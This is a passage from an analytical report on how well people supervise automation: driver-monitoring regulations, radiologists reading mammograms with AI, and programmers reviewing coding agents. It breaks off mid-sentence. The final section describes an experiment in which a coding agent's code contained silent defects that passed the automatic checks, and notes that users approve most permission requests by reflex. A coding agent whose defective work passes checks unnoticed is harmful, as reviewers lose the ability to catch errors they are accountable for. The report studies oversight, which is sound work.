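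To approve a model, testers ask a driver to look at up to 14 places in the car, including each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver looks at each place once at low speed and once at higher speed, and the car has half a second beyond the limit to respond. If it misses a look, the testers can repeat the measurement twice, and the car fails only if it misses both repeats as well. Suppose a system misses one look in five at random. Its chance of passing all 28 measurements is:

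(1 − 0.2³)²⁸ = 0.80

A system that misses a fifth of all looks would therefore pass this test four times out of five. Manufacturers must also submit results from their own repeated trials with human drivers. The test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer agrees to them, which makes camera monitoring easier than it will be with many customers.

### Hands-on and eyes-on requests

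UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". Under EU law, it applies only to cars that have such a system. The separate distraction warning may switch off while the system is active and monitoring the driver.

The regulation requires the car to monitor both hands and gaze. Above 10 kilometres per hour, it must respond no later than this:

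1. If the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, the car asks for them back. It can wait another 5 seconds if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away.
2. If the driver's eyes have been off the driving task for 5 seconds, the car asks the driver to look back.
3. If the driver is still looking away 3 seconds later, the car repeats this request more strongly, with a sound or a vibration.
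4. Within another 5 seconds, it instructs the driver to take over immediately.
5. If the driver remains disengaged, the car starts bringing itself to a safe stop, at most 10 seconds after the first strengthened request.

The manufacturer defines which areas are relevant to driving at a given moment, but the dashboard does not count. A look back at the road can count as renewed engagement after only 200 milliseconds if that is long enough for the situation. Manufacturers must therefore also have a strategy for drivers who keep looking away briefly, although UNECE sets no time limit for this.

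The penalty for repeated inattention is mild. At a minimum, manufacturers must lock the driver out if the car has begun its emergency response more than once, but the lockout needs to last only until the driver restarts the car. George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, could end his lockouts the same way, by stopping briefly and resuming.

In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE acknowledges that a car may fail to comply with every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It also acknowledges that the monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

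Later amendments place less weight on whether drivers' hands are on the wheel. The first set lets some systems start manoeuvres themselves and skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). UNECE's members adopted a second set in June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further proposal, due for a vote in November 2026, that would let cars skip hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 kilometres per hour.

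GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) reproduces minutes in which Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving brought driver assistance systems too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before changing them. The chair of the task force replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct a safety deficiency, which does not answer the question. Drivers have less to do if they may take their hands off the wheel and the car chooses when to change lanes, yet the regulation leaves all the responsibility with them. Their gaze then becomes almost the only sign that they are meeting that responsibility.

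### Euro NCAP's tests

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) covers more kinds of inattention than the EU rule does. Each manufacturer declares when its system will respond, and laboratories check a sample of these claims:

| Driver's behaviour | When the system should recognise it |
|---|---|
| One long look away | After 3 to 4 seconds, as declared |
| Repeated short looks away, or phone use | After a declared total of time off the road |
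| Microsleep | After the eyes have been closed for 1 to 2 seconds, as declared |
| Sleep | After the eyes have been closed for 3 seconds |

The test driver sometimes shifts their gaze by turning the head, which Euro NCAP calls an "owl" movement, and sometimes mainly by moving the eyes, which it calls a "lizard" movement. A camera that tracks only the head will miss many lizard movements. The driver also leans towards the passenger's footwell, turns to look at the back seat, and in each test wears a randomly chosen accessory that may obscure part of the face. These conditions are closer to ordinary driving than those of the EU approval test.

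Euro NCAP also checks whether the car changes its behaviour when the driver looks away. In some tests, the car should make its collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive within a second of the driver's eyes leaving the road. If the camera wrongly classes an attentive driver as distracted, the driver only gets a collision warning slightly early.

### One driver's glances under three rules

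Suppose a driver is travelling at 90 kilometres per hour, or 25 metres per second, with a phone in their lap. They look at it five times for 2 seconds, with 1 second on the road between looks, and then drive attentively until a minute after the start, when they look down again and do not look up. The table gives the latest time at which each rule would require a response, assuming the manufacturer has told Euro NCAP that its system warns after a total of 10 seconds of short looks.

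| Seconds | Driver | EU distraction warning | UN Regulation 171 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Five short looks at the phone | None required | Depends on the manufacturer's strategy | Warning at about 14 |
| 60 | Starts a long look at the phone | | | |
| 63 to 64 | Still looking down | Warning at 63.5 | | Warning between 63 and 64 |
| 65 | Still looking down | | Eyes-on request | |
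| 68 | Still looking down | | Stronger request | |
| 73 | Still looking down | | Instruction to take over | |
| 78 | Still looking down | | Car starts to stop itself | |

The EU and UN columns apply to different kinds of driving, since the EU warning may be off when the car is steering. A driver steering by hand gets a warning after 3.5 seconds, while one supervising the car may get none until 5 seconds. The longer delay makes some sense because an assisted car will usually stay in its lane while the driver looks down. But drivers are more likely to become complacent in an assisted car, and they have more reason to look away if it is reliable. The car will have travelled 450 metres since the driver last saw the road by the time it has to start stopping.

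The five short looks are harder to deal with because none of them reaches the EU limit, even though they add up to 10 seconds, in which the car covers 250 metres without the driver watching the road. The rule allows a manufacturer to ignore brief glances back at the road when it times a look, so a strict system might count two of these looks as one. But nothing requires a system to ignore a glance back that lasts a full second.

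A review published by the European Commission cites a stricter threshold from a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, which counts a driver as distracted after more than 2 seconds of looking away within any 6-second window. By that standard, the driver with the phone would be distracted as soon as the second look began, 3 seconds into the drive. The review also found two contradictory thresholds for the total time that a distracting task should take. There is therefore no agreed point at which looking away becomes dangerous, and the choice of 3.5 seconds is a compromise that a machine can enforce.

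Small differences between the limits can matter in a crash. In Tempe, a warning at the EU limit would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact, and Vasquez could have stopped in time if she had braked within about 1.4 seconds. A request at the UN limit would have come when she was already looking up.

### Missed inattention and false alarms

A shorter time limit catches more inattentive drivers but also interrupts more drivers who are only checking a mirror control or the speed. Lowering how confident the software must be that the driver is looking down has the same effect. This trade-off can be measured by the detector's sensitivity, the share of inattentive periods in which it warns, and its specificity, the share of attentive periods in which it does not.

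Suppose a car divides driving into short intervals and the driver is inattentive in 5 per cent of them. In 10,000 intervals, the driver is inattentive in 500 and attentive in 9,500. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity gives 450 correct warnings and 475 false ones:

share of warnings that are correct = 450 / (450 + 475) = 49 per cent

The detector is right about 90 per cent or more of the intervals of either kind, yet slightly more than half of its warnings are false, because there are so many more attentive intervals in which to make a mistake. A manufacturer could adjust the same detector to warn more or less readily. The figures for the other two settings are also invented, but show what it would gain and lose:

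| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inattentive intervals missed | False alarms | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns readily | 98% | 85% | 10 | 1,425 | 26% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 50 | 475 | 49% |
| Warns reluctantly | 70% | 99% | 150 | 95 | 79% |

The top row may not be the safest, even though a false alarm harms nobody directly, because a driver who gets three false warnings for every correct one may learn to ignore them all or switch the system off. The EU rule lets drivers switch it off, but the system must come back on at the next start. Euro NCAP checks that drivers cannot turn the monitoring off with one quick press of a button, which discourages them from doing so but does not reduce the false warnings.

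The EU approval test counts only the times a system fails to detect a driver looking away. Manufacturers have a general duty to minimise false alarms in real driving, but the rule sets no maximum rate. Euro NCAP's testers drive on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and it may withhold points if the problem is serious. These checks are useful, but they don't give manufacturers a numerical target either.

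The share of correct warnings also depends on how often the driver is inattentive. If a careful driver is inattentive in 1 per cent of intervals, the middle setting gives 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so 15 per cent are correct. An investigator who treats a single warning as proof of inattention will therefore be wrong most often about the most careful drivers. Two warnings in succession would be much stronger evidence. For a driver who is inattentive in 5 per cent of intervals, as in the original example, they would be correct about 94 per cent of the time if the driver's state stayed the same and the detector's errors were unrelated. But errors often have a lasting cause, such as glasses or an unusual seating position, so the same driver may get false warnings for the whole journey.

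### Drivers who watch but do not respond

These calculations all concern whether a camera correctly detects where a driver is looking. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested whether drivers who look at a hazard will respond to it. In three test-track experiments, 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

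Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, still crashed into the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes.

No rule described above would require a distraction warning for these drivers, because they were doing everything the rules measure. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations. The drivers looked at the object but did not understand that they had to act, presumably because the car had handled everything else for half an hour. In the experiments with gauges laid over the tracking display, by contrast, participants looked without noticing. A driver may see a stopped car and still wait for the automation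 to brake, as McGee apparently expected his Tesla to do.

Gaze is still useful despite this result, because a driver who is looking at the hazard at least has a chance to respond, and most of the 76 did not crash. Some of those who hit the garbage bag may have thought it harmless, although the researchers also used a stationary car. But the finding shows a limit to what reminders can achieve, since the drivers who intervened and those who did not would have had the same record of perfect compliance.

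Drivers also learn how to satisfy the reminders. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported a month-long study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for just over 12,000 miles. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. After the first week, warnings became 26 per cent more frequent, but the number that escalated fell by 64 per cent.

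The drivers may have triggered fewer escalated warnings because they had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. That is at least as likely as their having become much more attentive, so counting only escalated warnings could mislead an engineer. The study was small and tested a steering check, not a camera. But drivers can also learn a fixed limit of 3.5 seconds, and those who do may take more 3-second looks away from the road.

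### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes almost the opposite approach to supervision. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
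- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

This list comes much closer to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, particularly epistemic access and causal power, than anything in the vehicle rules does. A driver in the experiment by Victor and colleagues would have passed a gaze-camera check but might have failed a test of whether they understood when to intervene.

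Article 14, however, contains no such test. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, no limit on how long an overseer may look away, and no rate at which they should catch errors. It calls for awareness of automation bias but doesn't explain how a provider or inspector would establish that an overseer has it. Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone would not be enough, even if they could measure it.

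The lack of numbers is reasonable. Drivers of all cars need to watch roughly the same thing, so a legislator can decide which directions count as looking away. But someone who reviews job applications may need ten seconds for one and ten minutes for another, and a minimum time would mostly lead reviewers to leave files open. For many of these jobs, a better measure would be whether reviewers catch planted errors, as in baggage screening. The general wording of Article 14 allows such tests, but it also allows an employer to give reviewers training and a stop button without ever checking whether they catch errors.

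A more specific provision covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The rule sets a minimum number of overseers, but following it does not show that they examined the match carefully.

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law, but calls for the Commission to take requirements such as those in Article 14 into account when it writes future vehicle rules. For now, drivers in Europe are therefore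 subject to measures of attention but no general test of understanding. Overseers of other high-risk systems will face such a test, but their attention won't be measured.

### Storage and use as evidence

None of these rules treats a record of driver attention as proof of liability. The vehicle rules set requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a car, and Euro NCAP only rates cars. UNECE repeatedly states in Regulation 171 that the driver remains responsible, but also that the regulation is not meant to impose requirements on drivers. A driver who looks away for six seconds has therefore not broken it. National traffic and liability law determines whether that driver was negligent and whether the manufacturer shares the blame.

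The EU rule also allows the distraction warning system to continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop, and requires it to work without identifying the driver biometrically. Regulation 2019/2144, the law under which the Commission issued the rule, also requires the data to be deleted immediately after processing and forbids making them available to third parties. A European investigator therefore should not expect to get video of the driver's face from this system, like the video that showed Vasquez looking down. Other cameras in the car may be subject to different rules.

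Two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for their suppliers, proposed a partial exception in 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Event data recorders, which store information about a crash, would include distraction warnings and Level 2 driver monitoring warnings from the 240 seconds before a collision, and drowsiness warnings from the preceding 600 seconds. It remains a proposal, and in June 2026 governments and industry still disagreed about some of the recording requirements.

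Such a record would contain warnings but no gaze data, which would protect the driver's privacy better than a video but make the record hard to interpret. If it showed a distraction warning three minutes before a crash, the driver could not easily prove the warning was false, because the system would already have deleted any data that might show where they were looking. A driver with no recorded warnings might have been watching the road, or might have spent four minutes repeatedly looking at a phone for three seconds at a time.

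## Radiologists reading scans with AI

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, review separate scans rather than supervise a continuous process. They write a report on each scan and are accountable for it even if software examined the scan first. Much of the research on AI in this work concerns mammography screening, in which radiologists look for breast cancer in X-rays of women without symptoms.

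### Ways of working and the records they leave

Hospitals combine radiologists with AI in three main ways:

- The radiologist reads the scan, then sees the AI's result and can change their mind.
- The radiologist sees the AI's result from the start.
- The AI selects the scans that a radiologist will read.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied German screening sites where software tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious scans, the software showed nothing unless a radiologist judged the scan unsuspicious. It then marked the suspicious area with an alert, which the radiologist had to accept or reject.

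These alerts leave an informative record, because the radiologist has already committed to an opinion. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But the acceptance rate does not show how carefully they looked again. The initial opinion is not fully independent either, because the radiologist can see when a scan has no "normal" tag, which means the scan is more suspicious than most.

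If radiologists see the AI's result from the start, the hospital can record how long they took and whether they agreed with it, but not what they would have concluded alone.

If the AI selects which scans radiologists read, there is no record of anyone engaging with the rest. Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Screening would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than it did without AI, and recalled 15 per cent fewer women for further tests. But it would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the 154,891 scans tagged "normal". Whoever decided that those scans needed no reader would be accountable for the misses.

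### Reading time as evidence

Radiologists in the German study took a median of 16 seconds over a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds over an untagged one and 99 seconds over one with an alert. A woman whose cancer went unnoticed in 16 seconds might reasonably suspect neglect. However, the tagged scans contained very few cancers. Using the mean reading times, which were 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 for the others, the time needed to read each scan once works out as follows:

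tagged "normal": 154,891 × 39 seconds / 20 cancers = 84 hours per cancer found

all others: 105,848 × 67 seconds / 1,659 cancers = 71 minutes per cancer found

Radiologists can sensibly spend less time on the tagged scans for the same reason that a drone overseer can check a reliable drone less often, but this does not establish that 16 seconds is enough. It is also unclear whether the tag made them read faster, because tagged scans are probably easier and the researchers could not measure reading times without the AI.

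Reading time is also a crude measure of attention. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, the workstation measured the time from when the images loaded to when the radiologist submitted the report, so a phone call in between would count as reading time. Longer readings are not necessarily better. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, readings in which radiologists followed an AI suggestion that overstated the danger took an average of 113 seconds, compared with 79 seconds for all readings. Difficult scans probably take longer and also lead to more mistakes.

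Reading time is most informative when it is very short. The German programme takes four mammogram images of each woman, and nobody can examine them properly in two seconds.

### When the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

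| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same scans without a suggestion.

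Trials of real systems have had much more favourable results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. In the German study, detection was 17.6 per cent higher with AI, although radiologists there chose when to use it.

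Radiologists can still do worse with AI than alone on the scans it gets wrong, as Skitka's students did with their flight aid. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent alone to 39 per cent with the AI. Even if screening improves overall, the women whose cancers the AI misses may be worse off than if their radiologist had worked alone.

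False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy scans that the AI wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. A mark may have prompted them to check something specific, as with Skitka's commission errors.

Less experienced readers may be easier to mislead with a false AI mark. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the scans with false marks as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 per cent when they saw the marks. The very experienced readers' ratings did not change. The study had only nine readers, so it is only tentative evidence that experience protects against false alarms.

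Radiologists may also examine an opinion more critically when it comes from a machine. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists another reader's marks to check. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI rather than a colleague. Telling them whether the first reader was human or AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. Even so, their final decisions were less accurate after an AI reading than after a colleague's (80.8 per cent correct, against 85.0), mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms. Overall, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms, but only 20 of 52 missed cancers.

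### Eye-tracking and missed findings

Eye-tracking can help to explain how a radiologist missed something. In 1978, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. They divided the missed nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them:

- In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. These made up about 30 per cent of the misses.
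- In a recognition error, the radiologist looked at it too briefly to recognise it (about 25 per cent).
- In a decision error, the radiologist looked for long enough to recognise it but did not report it (about 45 per cent).

In about 70 per cent of the misses, a gaze record would have shown the radiologist looking at the right place. Researchers also have to choose how long a look must last to count as a decision, and they cannot tell from that threshold what the radiologist was thinking.

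In a 2013 study, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, yet 20 of the radiologists did not notice it. Most of those 20 had looked directly at it. An investigator with only the gaze record might conclude that they had seen the gorilla and decided not to mention it. However, the radiologists were looking for nodules, so the experiment is better evidence about unexpected findings than about how often radiologists miss what they are searching for.

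Taib and colleagues used eye-tracking to study how AI changes the way radiologists search scans. When reading scans with cancers that the AI missed, radiologists fixated (rested their eyes on a point) 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That is a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, although the detection rate fell by almost half with the AI. A hospital could not use such a small difference to identify a careless reading.

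Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying the results suggest "reduced search effort". The breast radiologist Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, saying the eye-tracking explained the mechanism. This claim is too strong, because a fixation rate does not show whether the readers who missed a cancer had looked at it.

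A narrower search can also be an improvement. Technology Networks describes a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately while looking at less of the breast, and their reading time hardly changed. Looking at less of the image helps if the AI has marked the right place but is dangerous if it has not. An investigator can easily say afterward where the radiologist should have looked because the investigator, unlike the radiologist at the time, knows where the cancer was.

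Gaze records are limited as evidence of blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence from those who know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It associates the first with negligence and the second with excessive deference. A gaze record may help to show that a radiologist never consulted part of an image. To show deference, a hospital would need evidence that the radiologist had recognised the abnormality, such as a record that they rated it suspicious and withdrew the rating after seeing the AI's result.

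### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, a researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues have tested how lay people judge radiologists who miss something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, then said whether the radiologist had met their duty of care, the standard of care that a doctor owes a patient. The table gives the percentage who said no and so sided with the patient:

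| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Telling them the AI's error rate made them more lenient, though the effect was clear only for the brain bleed. Their leniency was reasonable because rejecting an alarm that is wrong half the time is less careless than rejecting one that is almost always right.

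In 2026, the researchers used the brain-bleed case again to test whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 282 participants read about an AI that correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and a radiologist who saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding more dangerous and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had looked at it once without the AI and again with it.

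Among participants told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) among those told of two. Given the sample sizes, the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points. With two readings, the radiologist fared about as well as the one in the earlier experiment who used no AI.

It is unclear whether participants were rewarding visible engagement or better care. They were not responding to a better result, because both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same harm. But a second reading is additional care as well as visible engagement. Participants may also have valued that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the study did not examine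 their reasons. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result, and another who spent twice as long on a single reading.

Bernstein and colleagues expect two readings to improve accuracy by making radiologists less likely to fixate on the AI's answer, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*. The juror study cannot test this. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the best test is to have radiologists read the same scans under different arrangements.

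Real trials would also differ from the experiment because jurors hear expert witnesses, discuss the case with one another, and may see the scan itself. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as observing that once someone points out an abnormality, it is hard to convince jurors that missing it was excusable. Two readings could then look worse than one, since the radiologist would have missed the abnormality twice.

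### Liability and steps taken for the record

Fear of liability may lead radiologists to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. In the German study, only about 9 per cent of alerts led to a cancer diagnosis after a radiologist accepted them. A radiologist who accepted every alert would probably have sent many more healthy women for further examination, but a jury would see only the rare rejected alert that was right.

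A hospital might also require two readings, one before the AI's result and one after, because they look good in court. Radiologists short on time could then enter "normal" after a glance, wait for the AI's result, and examine the scan carefully only on the second reading. The record would show both readings in the correct order, but the first opinion would be worthless.

Pesapane recommends that radiologists form an opinion before opening the AI's result and write a line about every disagreement with it. These notes are meant to show where the AI fails in a particular department. But if lawyers can later use the notes against them, radiologists may write defensively or avoid disagreeing at all.

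A radiologist's first opinion, unlike a driver's hands on a steering wheel, can be right or wrong, so a hospital can check it against cancers that later tests confirm. At the German study's rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see about 31 cancers. If they find 80 per cent of these before seeing the AI's result, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. That is too wide to rank competent radiologists, but the hospital could easily use a year's results to identify someone who always enters "normal" and waits for the AI.

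## Programmers supervising coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software. The programmer describes a goal, such as adding refunds to a billing system, in ordinary language. The agent reads the existing code, plans the work, edits files, runs commands, and uses any error messages to correct its mistakes. Like a radiologist, the programmer remains accountable for the result, but may have to judge hundreds of lines that they neither wrote nor watched the agent write. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code.

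A programmer can supervise an agent at four points:

1. They approve its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.
2. They read its changes, usually as a "diff", which displays the lines the agent added and removed.
3. They run tests, which check whether the code gives the right output for particular inputs.
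4. They accept the result. On GitHub, a set of changes arrives as a "pull request", and accepting it means merging it into the project's code.

An error that survives all four steps may have no effect until unusual circumstances arise. Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's previous positions whenever it reclassified her, and a test would not have exposed that fault if the software recognised the pedestrian immediately. If an agent writes code for a car's brakes or a radiotherapy machine, the programmer who accepts it may have to answer for an injury years later. Most of the evidence on how well programmers supervise agents comes from ordinary software, where mistakes do less harm.

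### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not detect. In the other two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The tasks came in two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and participants saw their results after the first round. Their code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

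In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a member's charges and refunds. The defective version passed the checks but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. They readily identified the visible failures, where a comment pointed to the problem. Success with silent defects ranged from one participant in 12 to nine in 12, depending on the task. It also rose with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than the others.

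Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. One participant explained that failing a task in the first round had made them suspect a trap. Programmers at work rarely learn so promptly and reliably what they missed, so the 28 per cent figure may be closer to ordinary practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants did about as well on silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

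### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they evaluated the agent's work.
- Behavioural oversight is what they observably did to evaluate it, such as running extra tests or rereading the requirements.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

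Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An employer who wants effective oversight will usually have evidence only of the other two kinds.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared one person's ratings across tasks. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. An employer might therefore learn something by asking a programmer which of their own reviews was the least thorough, but not by comparing different programmers' ratings of themselves.

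The researchers also traced what participants did in each of the 71 cases:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk. They made extra checks in 92 per cent of cases in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent. They had begun to make better checks and to understand the results better. A log that recorded only whether people had made an extra check would have missed this improvement and made nearly everyone look diligent.

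Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described interacting with it without evaluating its work. One said that a long exchange with an agent could consist of little more than replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some knew they were not checking and had decided the task was not worth it, while others realised only after something had gone wrong. The interviewers asked specifically about times when people had accepted output without careful evaluation, so the answers show what such lapses are like but not how common they are.

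In the experiment, heart and breathing signals from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish one kind of task from another, or the defects that participants fixed from those they missed. Smart glasses recorded fewer fixations per minute when participants fixed a defect. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the one they fixed, so the overall difference may have reflected differences between people rather than between careful and careless reviews.

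Time on task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes per task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Presumably they spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so not all of it reflects more careful reading. They also went without typing for 62 per cent of the time when they fixed the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they did not, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

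A minimum review time for every task would still be a mistake. Participants finished the billing task fastest, in 6.1 minutes on average, and fixed its defect most often. They spent 8.7 minutes on the task with the lowest success rate, which involved merging overlapping time slots.

### Approval rates

Software companies can easily count how often programmers approve an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the rate alone cannot establish that. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100 per cent. The rate also leaves out actions that users are no longer asked to approve, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission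 requests switched off.

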